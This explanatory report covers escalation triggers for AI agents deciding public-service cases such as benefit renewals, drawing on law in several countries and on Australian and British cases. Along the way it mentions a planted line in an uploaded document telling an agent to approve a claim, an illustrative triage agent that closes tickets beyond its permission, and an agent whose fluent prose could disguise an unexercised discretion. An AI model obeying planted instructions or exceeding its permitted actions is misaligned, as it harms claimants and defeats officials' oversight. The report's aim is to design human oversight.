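# When an AI agent in a public service should hand a case to a person

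## What is an escalation trigger?

An escalation trigger is a condition that requires an automated system to stop and pass a case, or one decision in it, to a person with authority to decide. Governments have begun to let AI agents answer enquiries and complete transactions about official records, licences and payments, and some plan to extend their use to benefits and tax. An agent that gets a benefit case wrong can leave someone without money before any official has opened the file. An agency that deploys an agent therefore has to write down in advance when the agent must stop.

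### Agents, chatbots and older automation

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal by using tools and changing records, as well as producing text. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search of a tax database, a function that sends a letter, or a function that writes "approved" into a case file. A language model reads the case so far, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again.

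A chatbot only produces text. One example is GOV.UK Chat, which the British government added to its GOV.UK app in May 2026. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes how it takes a question, retrieves official information and uses a language model to write an answer from it. A wrong answer about childcare support can do real harm, but the person still has to act on it, and the chatbot doesn't change the government's records.

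The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the range between the two with the example of scheduling a meeting. At the lowest of four levels, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it books the meeting on a general instruction and notifies the user. At the fourth, it watches for changes, rebooks within set limits and escalates exceptions. Escalation appears only at the fourth level, which makes sense because at the lower levels a person is already choosing, approving or giving the instruction.

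Older rule-based automation also changes records, often in very large numbers, but somebody wrote every branch of it beforehand. The same facts produce the same result, and a lawyer can read the rule. Hand-offs to staff are written into the rules too, such as sending a form with no date of birth to a clerk. An agent's branches are not all written out in advance. Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, called agentic AI "nondeterministic" in remarks that MeriTalk reported in June 2026, and he urged agencies to keep testing and sampling its work in production. An agent that stopped at a puzzling payslip on Monday may not stop at a similar one on Tuesday, unless something other than the model's own judgement makes it stop.

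### What agents already do in public services

The clearest live case is Diia.AI, an assistant on Ukraine's government services platform. It launched on the web portal on 1 September 2025 with one service, an income certificate (Kyrychenko, *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal*, 2025). A user types a request and the certificate arrives in their account. On 14 May 2026, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine announced the assistant's move to the phone app, still as an open beta (*Diia.AI on mobile*, 2026). There it generates residency certificates for adults and children within minutes. It also notifies people of traffic fines and provides a payment link, but users make the payment themselves. The ministry claims 3 million users in the app's first month (EconoTimes, *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First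 Month*, 2026).

Abu Dhabi goes a little further in one respect with AutoGov, a function added to its services app, TAMM, in October 2025. According to the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025), AutoGov automatically handles licence renewals, utility payments and bookings for routine health appointments, within preferences that the user sets. According to a case study by Apolitical, users then need not request each action, so AutoGov can spend their money on a day when they haven't asked it to do anything.

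Britain is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced, in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to build an optional assistant for job seekers. A pilot was expected later that year. The government presents the project as part of a plan to use AI agents in national services, but the assistant will start by giving career advice and helping people find work. The Department for Work and Pensions, in its tender *Conversational AI Platform* (2026), sought a supplier for a system that works out why people are calling and sends them to the right member of staff or to self-service. The estimated value was £23.4 million including VAT. That system would not decide claims, but it could still send a caller who has run out of food to self-service when they need to speak to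 a person.

According to their governments, the Ukrainian and Abu Dhabi systems do only fairly safe work without a person. They produce documents from existing records or repeat transactions that the user has chosen. Neither government describes its agent as refusing, cutting or reclaiming anything, and neither launch announcement lists conditions under which the agent must hand a case to an official. Deciding benefit claims would go considerably further than what either system does.

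### Fixed and threshold triggers

A supermarket self-checkout uses two kinds of escalation trigger. When a customer scans a bottle of wine, the machine calls an assistant, even if the customer is clearly old enough to buy it. This is a fixed trigger, which depends on the kind of decision or event and applies however confident the system is. The machine also weighs the shopping and stops if the weight differs from the expected weight by more than a set amount. This is a threshold trigger, which fires when a measured signal crosses a set value.

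Both can go wrong in two ways. A missed escalation is a case that a person should have decided but that the system completed. For example, a fifteen-year-old scans wine under the barcode of a grape juice of the same weight and leaves with it, and no assistant comes. If a customer rests her handbag on the scale and this brings the assistant over, that is a needless escalation, a case sent to a person although the system would have handled it correctly and lawfully.

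In a benefits service, a fixed trigger might stop the agent at every refusal, and a threshold trigger might stop it whenever its estimated confidence in a decision falls below 92%. The fixed trigger requires only that the system can recognise a refusal. The threshold trigger also requires a reliable confidence estimate, which is not guaranteed because a model can be confident when it is wrong.

### An invented example: 20,000 renewals a month

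A hypothetical agency pays a means-tested benefit, whose amount depends on a household's income and savings. Awards run out after a year, and an agent handles 20,000 renewals a month. For each one, it reads last year's award, fetches earnings from the tax authority, compares them with the claimant's form, asks for any missing papers, calculates the new amount and writes the renewal into the record. Claimants can talk to it in a chat window while it works.

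Suppose that 1,000 of those 20,000 cases contain something a person should decide. In one, the agent is about to refuse the claim. In another, the payslip doesn't match the tax record. In a third, the claimant has written that she will lose her flat if the money is late. Suppose the agency's triggers send 2,800 cases to a person: 900 of the 1,000, and 1,900 others that the agent would have got right. The agency then has 1,900 needless escalations and 100 missed ones.

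Staff notice the 1,900 needless escalations immediately because those cases are on their desks. The 100 missed cases look like the rest of the 17,200 completed renewals. Some will surface months later as an appeal or a debt, and some never will. Nearly all the early complaints therefore concern needless escalations, and an agency that adjusts its triggers in response to complaints will tend to escalate fewer cases. Those complaints still deserve attention, because reviewers (the officials who receive escalated cases and can change the outcome) may stop reading closely when most of the cases they receive didn't need escalating.

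Moving a threshold usually reduces one error and increases the other. If the agency raises its confidence requirement from 92% to 97%, it will probably catch some of the 100, but it will send reviewers at least as many cases as before. Only a better signal, or a trigger for something the old ones didn't cover, can reduce both errors.

### Who or what can fire a trigger

The agent itself can trigger an escalation if its developers give it a tool for referring cases to a reviewer and instruct it when to use that tool. It has access to more of the case than any other automated part of the system, including the form, the payslip and the whole chat. But it will use the tool only if it detects a problem, and the mistake that makes a case need human review often also prevents the agent from detecting that need. For example, an agent that has misread a monthly wage as a weekly one has no reason,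 based on that reading, to refer the case.

Separate code between the agent and the case system can detect triggers instead, by checking each action the agent attempts. It works well for dates, amounts and types of decision, but is nearly useless for interpreting a sentence such as "I haven't told my husband about this account".

To check sentences, an agency can add a second model that reads the conversation as it runs and raises a flag. *Diia.AI*, an article Fedorov wrote as Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, describes a related feature of the Diia.AI system, a filter that screens every user query and blocks harmful or suspicious content. But a trigger must also pass the case to an official, and blocking a message doesn't do that. The second model makes mistakes too, and if it resembles the first, it may make them in the same places.

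A member of the public can trigger escalation by asking for a person. They know things that aren't in any record, and they may be the only one who knows that the record is wrong. But they can object only to what they notice, and a claimant whose award falls by a few pounds may assume that the agency is right.

Staff have the advantage of looking across cases. Thirty renewals showing no earnings from the same employer in a week suggest a broken data feed, though a single one would be unremarkable. An illustrative case in the Government of Canada guide uses both staff and code. A triage agent is only allowed to draft replies, but during a surge in demand it starts triggering ticket closures. Code pauses the agent at the first such attempt and alerts the team, who have a one-click stop button and a tested way to reopen the affected cases.

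### Why the rule should sit outside the model

An agency can put the same escalation condition in the agent's instructions or in separate software. For example, it can instruct the agent to send any case with changed income to a reviewer, or it can have the software reject the agent's attempt to approve such a case. Instructions work only if the model reads the case correctly and follows them.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives a sample policy of the second version in *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The example was written to promote a product and doesn't describe an actual deployment. It covers renewals of SNAP, the US food assistance programme. One rule lets the agent approve a case only if the case is a SNAP renewal, the system has detected no change of income and the confidence score is at least 0.92. Another rule forbids approval if income has changed,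 and prohibitions override permissions.

The prohibition protects against mistakes in permissions added later. The existing permission already requires unchanged income, but somebody might add a new one for small awards, to clear a backlog, and forget about income. The prohibition would still block every case in which income has changed.

Suppose the invented agency uses this rule, and its agent overlooks a claimant's second job. The agent concludes that nothing has changed, reports 98% confidence and tries to approve the case. But a separate program has compared the tax record with last year's and marked the income as changed. The rule checks that mark and rejects the approval. The agent's reasoning doesn't affect the outcome, and neither would a line hidden in an uploaded document telling the model to approve.

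The reliability of an escalation rule depends on what sets the mark. If the agent sets it, the rule repeats the agent's mistake. AWS's sample doesn't specify which component detects the income change or how the system produces its confidence score. The weakness is clearer in another pattern that AWS proposes, in which code checks each action as the agent takes it. For example, a denial to a household with a child under five would go to a supervisor. AWS says such rules draw on context that the agent surfaces, so if the agent doesn't mention the child, the rule won't send the denial to a supervisor.

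No rule of this type can catch everything, however good the data. No field in the record shows that a partner moved out last week. A rule that checks approvals also can't catch mistakes the agent makes in conversation. If the agent wrongly tells a claimant that she no longer qualifies and she gives up, there is no attempted approval for the rule to reject. The same is true if the agent leaves a case waiting.

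A prohibition only stops the action, so another part of the system has to send the case to a reviewer. Otherwise, a blocked renewal remains unprocessed while the old award runs out. AWS suggests a workflow that pauses at a checkpoint and continues only after a person approves.

### What Canada and Australia require

Two governments have published guidance specifically on AI agents. The Government of Canada tells departments to build in a review step before an agent takes any action that changes the state of a system, including sending, publishing, approving, spending and updating records, unless the action's impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible". Departments should also set out how issues escalate and to whom, name someone accountable for the agent, appoint a delegate for absences and plan staff time for oversight. After deployment, they should review escalation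 rates.

The review step is, in effect, a very broad fixed trigger. Every approval in the renewal example changes a record and commits money, so all 20,000 would need a person's confirmation unless the department could show that the exception applied. At three minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of checking a month. The guide does not specify whether a renewal at an unchanged amount counts as trivially reversible. The department can easily correct the record, but recovering an overpayment from someone who has spent it on rent is harder. The guide's other hint about conditions for escalation is a passing example of a useful agent that escalates "ambiguous or borderline files" to human decision-makers, but it does not define "ambiguous" or "borderline".

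On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on agentic AI to the government's AI technical standard. The addendum separates what agencies must do from what they should do. Agencies must have a human who is accountable for the AI agent's decisions. They must also have either a person in the loop, who approves at set points, or a person on the loop, who watches the running system and steps in. The required measures include human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions and documented escalation pathways.

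Under the second heading, which covers decision points, the Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to identify every conditional branch in the agent's work, attach escalation protocols and human reviews to each decision point, and build safeguards into the decision logic so that agents cannot bypass approvals. This is the part of the addendum closest to a set of triggers, but it is only a recommendation (a "should"). That is a little odd, because the Digital Transformation Agency warns in the introduction that a lack of clear decision points and approvals raises the risk of cascading errors.

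The two documents require, or at least recommend, escalation, but mostly leave agencies to decide when it should happen. The closest the Australian text comes to naming a condition is "irreversible or high-risk", and each agency must decide what counts as high risk. Neither document lists conflicting evidence, a claimant's distress or three failures at the same task as a reason to stop the agent.

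There is a decent argument for letting each agency set its own triggers. An agent that issues residency certificates and one that suspends payments need different triggers, and a central list would be either too vague to use or wrong for some agencies. The drawback is that two Australian agencies could both follow the addendum while one sends every benefit refusal to a person and the other sends none of the small ones because it classed them as low risk. The law limits this freedom where it reserves a decision for a person. Elsewhere, the agency has to write the trigger itself, specifying the action or signal that sets it off, the source of the data and the reviewer who receives the case.

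## Which decisions must a person take, however sure the agent is?

If the law reserves a decision for a person, an agent may not take it, however sure it is, so these cases need a fixed trigger for handover. Such decisions are hard to identify because statutes seldom list them by name. Under some laws the test is how much a decision affects someone, and under others it is how risky the whole system is. In German administrative law, it is whether the official has any discretion. The same benefit renewal can require a person under one of these tests but not under another.

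### Legal and similarly significant effects

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this right as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it.

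The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually have to rely on the third, since someone who depends on a payment is hardly free to refuse consent. According to the CJEU, the safeguards in such a law must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision.

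Article 22 covers favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, because renewing an award in full has a legal effect on the claimant, just as refusing it does. If no law authorises automation, the invented agency needs a person to decide all 20,000 of its monthly renewals. If a law does authorise it and lets claimants ask for a person afterwards, Article 22 may not require one for any renewal until a claimant asks. The agency can therefore use Article 22 to work out whether it needs a statute, but the article is little help in choosing which renewals to escalate.

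Britain inherited Article 22 but has since relaxed it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaces it with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026.

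A narrower prohibition still applies to decisions based even partly on special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion. An agent may make these decisions alone only with explicit consent to all the processing, or where there is a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority. An agent that renews awards on income and savings alone can avoid the restriction. But suppose a claimant uploads a hospital letter to explain why her form is late. If the letter plays any part in a decision, the restriction applies, and the agency must have the right legal authority or stop the agent. It is much easier for code to detect that a letter has arrived than to show that a model which read it gave it no weight, so it is safer to hand over the case when the letter arrives.

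A British agency also has duties beyond the safeguards in Article 22C. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that many automated decisions outside these provisions still require human review, under either wider data protection law or other rules that bind public bodies.

### A score can be the decision

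An agency can still fall under Article 22 when its agent only recommends and an official decides, as *OQ v Land Hessen* shows. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

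The CJEU disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank couldn't do so because it generally wouldn't have the information.

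As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how the score worked in practice. An agency therefore can't settle the matter by showing that its workflow ends with an official. It has to count how often officials follow the agent. Suppose the agent marks 800 renewals a month as "probably ineligible". The mark looks very much like the decision if officials refuse 790 of them, and more like advice if they refuse 450. The CJEU set no percentage, and 790 refusals could also mean that the agent is usually right and the officials checked carefully, so the agency would also have to look at what they did with the files.

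It is less clear how far the judgment applies to government. It concerned a score that one company produced and another used, and the CJEU's argument about the gap depended on there being three parties. In a benefits agency, the agent and the official belong to the same organisation, which can explain the work of both. British courts also don't have to follow a CJEU judgment from 2023. But the CJEU's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on the parties being companies, and the British Act requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced a decision when judging whether a person was meaningfully involved. I would be wary of any design that counts only the official's click as a decision, so that the rules don't cover the agent's mark.

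### Impact levels, high-impact AI and high-risk AI

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* assigns each system as a whole to one of four impact levels. At Levels I and II, where effects are usually brief or reversible, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but the May 2026 version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* still describes requirements for human involvement that rise with the level.

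The tool is a questionnaire that sets the level from the percentage scored on 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points in total. Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy work. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score. Suppose a renewals agent scores 90 out of 169. That is 53%, or Level III, so a person must take the final decisions. With the reduction, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. On the published formula, the same agent may then refuse claims alone, although a wrong refusal does the claimant as much harm as before. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, which keeps the risk score down when the question is about risk.

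A system's level is useful for deciding how much testing and scrutiny it needs, but it is a crude trigger for escalation because it is the same for an easy approval and a final refusal. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also applies the directive to systems that only assist an officer, so a department can't avoid the assessment by leaving the last step to a person.

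In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This can include an agent that only recommends a decision. Federal agencies must test and monitor high-impact systems, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people access to human review and appeal. But the memorandum doesn't require a person to make the decision to refuse a benefit, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the required practices in particular cases.

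The EU AI Act classes as high-risk most AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except for certain biometric identifications, which two people must generally verify. These duties don't apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to benefits systems and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

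### Does the official have a choice?

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) is much closer to a usable trigger for handing a case to a person. In Lexmea's text of the Act, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it weigh individual circumstances, typically by saying that it "may" do something. A margin of judgment is narrower and arises when a statute uses an open term and the courts leave the authority some room in applying it, as they do with examination marks.

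Broadcasting fees are an easy case for automation because German households pay a flat charge. The provision in Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcaster issue fee notices automatically, again only if there is no discretion or margin of judgment. The law professor Annette Guckelberger (2024) notes in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that most German states have adopted section 35a.

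The invented agency exercises discretion when it decides whether to write off a debt because recovery would be unfair, but not when it calculates an award from income and savings. Deciding whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple is harder to classify. The official has to weigh rent payments, shopping habits and conflicting accounts, but under German doctrine a court could usually review the answer in full, so the decision need not involve discretion or a margin of judgment. Section 35a would then allow automation if another law permitted it.

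Finland's rule deals with this better. Section 53e of its Administrative Procedure Act permits an automated decision if the authority has judged in advance that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. An official could therefore settle only whether the two people are a couple, and the system could then calculate the award and issue the decision. But the rule also requires automated decisions to follow processing rules that people wrote in advance, so it is a poor fit for an agent whose model works out its own answer.

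Lawyers have to go through the statute provision by provision to turn either test into a trigger. They can start with words such as "may", "reasonable" and "appropriate", but "may" sometimes only confers a power, and a hardship clause can be in a different regulation. From this review they produce a list of provisions that require a person. Code can then reject any action under a listed provision unless an official has recorded a decision on the right question.

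In common-law countries, it is risky for an agency to try to avoid this by writing down how it will always use its discretion and automating that policy. Courts there generally let an authority have a policy but require it to stay open to exceptions. An agent can apply the policy, but a person still has to consider any claim that it shouldn't apply in a particular case.

### A box that summons an official

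German tax law lets the taxpayer raise that sort of objection in advance. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, the tax office may process a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. Section 150(7) requires the form to include a field for information that taxpayers think calls for an official. An entry in that field takes the return out of automatic processing. Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys, in *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld?*, trace the arrangement to a 2016 law intended to make assessment largely automatic.

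Recent forms ask for more specific reasons. Grant Thornton's *New codes in tax return forms* explains that taxpayers using code 500 on the 2026 VAT return must indicate whether the form had no place for a relevant fact, they deliberately disagree with the tax authority's reading of the law, they want staff to examine the facts in depth, or several of these apply. The form warns that using the code can lengthen processing.

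This trigger is unusually dependable because the software only has to detect the entry, without interpreting it. It also works before the decision, whereas the British right to human intervention concerns a decision the system takes. A person who knows that a record is wrong can therefore get an official to look before any payments stop.

Unlike older software, an agent built on a language model can read the explanation and may well produce a sensible reply, so an agency could be tempted to treat the box as just another input. That would defeat the box's purpose, because the taxpayer fills it in believing that an official should deal with the matter. The agent's assessment of its own competence shouldn't override that belief.

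Careful people may fill in the box just to be safe, and those who most need an official may not know that it matters. The warning about delays discourages needless entries, but it probably also discourages people who need their refund to pay the rent. A bill that went before the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a German state parliament, put the duty more broadly. It would require authorities using automation to consider any relevant facts a person stated about their case that the automatic procedure wouldn't find. This would protect people who put a fact in the wrong place, but a person or other software would have to spot it there.

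### How Australia went on cancelling payments

Australia added discretion to the law behind its Targeted Compliance Framework but not to the software. The framework penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss compulsory appointments or other tasks. After enough failures, they enter a "Penalty Zone", where the first failure costs them one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third leads to cancellation, after which they must wait four weeks and apply again.

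At that third failure, an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays income support, considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none and recorded the failure, the computer system immediately cancelled the payment. Until April 2022, this matched the statute, under which the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment in such a case. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. For example, someone might have missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up later the same day.

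Nobody changed the system or told officials to ask the new question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 job seekers lost their payments through these unlawful cancellations before the responsible department paused them in July 2024. After that pause, a further 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a different provision, and the department stopped those cancellations in September 2024. The department said it hadn't planned any change because it understood the amendment to reflect existing practice.

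Australian social security law allows computer programs to make decisions, but this general permission didn't make the cancellations lawful. In all 964 cases, an official had decided whether there was an excuse, and the system treated the answer as a decision to cancel. The framework would have passed an audit that only checked whether a person took part. A fixed trigger therefore has to specify the question that the person must answer, and the software must not infer that answer from the person's answer to a different question.

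This was conventional automation, not an AI agent, so the figure of 964 is not evidence of how often agents make mistakes. The legal problem is still relevant to agents, because the statute gave somebody a choice and neither the official nor the software considered it. An agent could make that omission harder to see by writing a fluent paragraph about the job seeker's circumstances, which would make the file look as though somebody had weighed them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman did not have to decide whether a model's paragraph could legally count as exercising the discretion.

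As a safeguard, an agency can link each automated action to the exact provision that authorises it. When Parliament amends that provision, the agency suspends the action until a lawyer has rechecked the trigger. In Australia, where the cancellations continued for two years and three months, such a check could have stopped them sooner. Agencies will also need to watch for new regulations under the British Act, because Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation which decisions count as similarly significant.

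### Should a system approve but never refuse?

Many agencies will want a simpler rule than a provision-by-provision list. One option is to let the system approve cases but require a person to take any adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, reduces, suspends or recovers something or imposes a penalty. The British Act draws a similar distinction in its rules for law enforcement, where a decision is significant only if its legal or similar effect is adverse. Its general rules also count favourable decisions as significant.

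Canada's immigration department applies a version of this to visitor visas. Its system sorts applications using patterns from past decisions and can approve eligibility in routine cases, but an officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. The department says the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal. Here too, the evidence comes from an older form of automation.

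WISeR, a trial in US Medicare that began in January 2026, covers requests for certain treatments in six states. Private companies use AI and other technology to help review the requests, but a licensed clinician must make any finding that a treatment doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules. The trial also shows a weakness of the one-sided rule, which requires a person only for refusals. Medicare pays the companies a share of the savings from care it doesn't cover, so the company that uses the clinician earns more when refusals rise.

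The main argument for the rule is that a wrong refusal can immediately leave someone without food or rent money, while a wrong approval usually costs the agency money first. The rule also takes little staff time. Suppose 600 of the 20,000 monthly renewals would end in a refusal or a lower award. Reviewing those for twenty minutes each would take 200 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to check every renewal for three minutes.

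Approvals can also do harm. If the agent misses a claimant's second job and overpays her by £60 a month, she may owe £720 after a year. She may not notice the mistake, whereas someone whose claim is refused at least knows about the refusal. Other approvals take something from a third party. Reducing one parent's child maintenance leaves the other parent with less, and giving one family a council flat keeps another family waiting. Finnish law generally allows automated decisions only if people can ask a human to reconsider them for free, but it exempts decisions that grant what a person asked for and don't concern another party. An agency can adopt the same limit by sending a case to a person if approving it would leave anyone worse off.

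Sending refusals to a queue can also hurt the people the rule is supposed to protect. A claimant normally can't appeal until she has been refused, so if a reviewer takes six weeks to issue a refusal the agent could have issued today, her appeal starts six weeks later. This delay is a reason to give reviewers a deadline and to let the agent ask for missing evidence in the meantime. A person should still issue the refusal, because many people never appeal and a quick wrong answer may end their claim.

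If the agent approves every easy case, reviewers see only the cases it didn't approve, and they may come to treat a case's arrival in their queue as evidence against the claimant. If they then refused nearly all of these cases, the agency would again have the problem in the SCHUFA judgment, even though the agent had never recommended a refusal.

### What counts as rights-affecting?

A rule about refusals also misses many of the ways in which people lose money. An agent can suspend a payment while it waits for a document, close a claim as incomplete or let an award run out. None of these needs a decision labelled "refuse". A trigger for rights-affecting decisions should therefore depend on what happens to the person, and the agency can put it as one question:

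*Would this action, or the agent's failure to act by a deadline, leave anyone with less money, service, legal status or time than they have now or have asked for, or make the outcome harder to challenge?*

If the answer is yes, a person decides. A person should also decide whenever the law allows discretion, even if the likely outcome is favourable.

| What is about to happen | Who decides? | Why |
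|---|---|---|
| The agent renews an award in full, with no discretion involved | Agent | Nobody loses anything |
| The agent grants part of what the claimant requested | Person | The rest is a refusal |
| The agent suspends payment until a payslip arrives | Person | The claimant has less money now, even if the agency pays it back later |
| The agent asks for a payslip within 14 days | Agent | The request itself takes nothing away |
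| The 14 days end without a reply | Person, before any penalty or closure | The missed deadline may cost the claimant the award |
| The agent closes a claim as withdrawn or incomplete | Person | The claim ends, perhaps without a refusal to appeal against |
| An award is about to expire while its renewal waits | Person | Doing nothing stops the payment |
| The agent marks a claimant as probably ineligible | Person, if the mark largely determines the outcome | The mark may already be the decision |

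Code can check most of this without the model. It can compare the proposed amount with last year's award and the amount requested, and block a change of status to "suspended" or "closed". To catch awards that are about to expire, it has to search the records daily, because an award can expire without the agent taking any action that the code could intercept. These checks don't cover what the agent tells a claimant in chat, so the agent should not tell her she is ineligible unless a reviewer has decided that, and it should always leave her a way to submit the claim.

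The test depends on the figures being right. If a claimant's rent has gone up but she hasn't asked for a larger award, she may lose money when the agent renews it at last year's amount. The code lets the renewal through because the award hasn't changed. Catching this case requires comparing the rent on her form with the rent in the agency's records.

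## When should contradictory data stop the agent?

When an agency compares claimants' forms with its own records, it will find mismatches, many with ordinary explanations such as a rent increase in April or a payslip from a different month. Sending every mismatch to a person would waste staff time. Letting the agent pick whichever figure looks more plausible would be worse, because that choice can decide whether someone gets paid. The agency therefore has to set rules in advance for how the agent may try to resolve a conflict and which unresolved conflicts must stop it.

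### Four kinds of conflict

If two official records disagree in a way that affects the case, and the agent can't resolve the disagreement, a person has to decide. Suppose the tax authority lists a claimant as employed until June, but another department recorded that she left the job in March. The agent can check that both records cover the same person and period, and it can fetch a third record. That record needs its own origin, such as a leaving certificate from the employer, because a copy of the tax record would add nothing. Instructing the agent to always follow the tax record makes sense only where the law treats that record as conclusive. Otherwise, every mistake in the tax records would become a mistake in someone's benefit.

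A record may also disagree with the claimant. The agent can then ask her one question, which should include both figures: "Your form gives your pay as £900 a month, but your employer reported £1,150 for June. Do you know why?" If she replies that June included a £250 bonus and her payslip confirms it, the agent can apply the rule on bonuses and carry on. If she stands by her figure but can't explain the difference, the agent must stop, because otherwise it would be deciding whether to believe her. It must also stop if she doesn't reply, because her silence could mean that she has something to hide or that the message went to an old address. More questions would mostly delay a review by somebody with authority.

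An incomplete or stale record is harder to spot, because there may be no second value to compare it with. If an airline's data show that a man left the country and nothing shows that he came back, he may still be abroad, or his return may be missing from the data. The agent can fetch a newer copy or check other records for signs that he returned, and code can reject any record older than a set age. But the agent must stop before it counts a missing record against someone.

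Sometimes nobody disputes the facts, but they fit two rules with different results. *HMRC froze 23,000 families’ child benefit over incomplete travel data* (Toth, 2025) reports that British parents can usually spend up to eight weeks abroad before their child benefit stops, or up to 12 in exceptional circumstances such as a death in the family. Suppose a mother goes away for a seven-week holiday, her father dies in the last week, and she stays for two more weeks. Her payments would stop under the eight-week limit but continue under the 12-week limit. Checking another database won't settle which limit applies, but the agent can ask why she stayed and check whether the agency has already written down how to treat such trips. If it hasn't, an official has to choose the rule, and the agency should record the decision so that the next such case doesn't need an official.

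### Which conflicts matter?

A conflict is material if the outcome depends on which version is right. To test this, the system works out the case once with each version and compares the results:

*Would the decision, the amount, the dates or any debt differ depending on which record is right?*

If they would differ, the case goes to a person. If they wouldn't, the agent notes the conflict in the file and proceeds.

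A claimant might report income of £900 a month when payroll shows £1,150. If the benefit has an income limit of £1,000, she qualifies on her own figure but not on her employer's, so a person has to decide. If the limit is £1,500, she qualifies on both, and the agent can proceed as long as the amount of the award doesn't depend on income. The table adds invented payment rates to this example.

| Rule for the award | Award at £900 | Award at £1,150 | Who decides? |
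|---|---|---|---|
| £200 a month if income is below £1,000 | £200 | Nothing | Person |
| £200 a month if income is below £1,500 | £200 | £200 | Agent, which notes the conflict |
| £400 a month, less 20p for each £1 of income, if income is below £1,500 | £220 | £170 | Person |

As with other triggers, software outside the model should do these calculations from the original figures. It should run the test before the agent asks the claimant anything, because there is no need to contact her if both figures lead to the same award. If the awards differ, the agent can make its one enquiry, and the software can then rerun the test on any remaining conflict.

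### Child benefit and the missing return flights

A 2025 case at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, shows what can happen when an organisation acts on a gap in its data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the fullest account. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. It may hear nothing from a family between the first claim for a newborn and the child's sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying for years after they emigrate. To help HMRC find such families, the Home Office, which holds international travel data, matched claimants against airline passenger records.

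HMRC staff acted on the results of this data matching, and no AI agent took part. HMRC told the auditors that it didn't use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end awards. The error rates are therefore not evidence of how often an agent would go wrong, but an agent working from the same matches would have the same gaps in its information.

Airlines send passenger details before departure, so somebody who cancelled at the last minute could appear to have left. The matching also used only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry or across the Irish land border could appear never to have returned. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data couldn't establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

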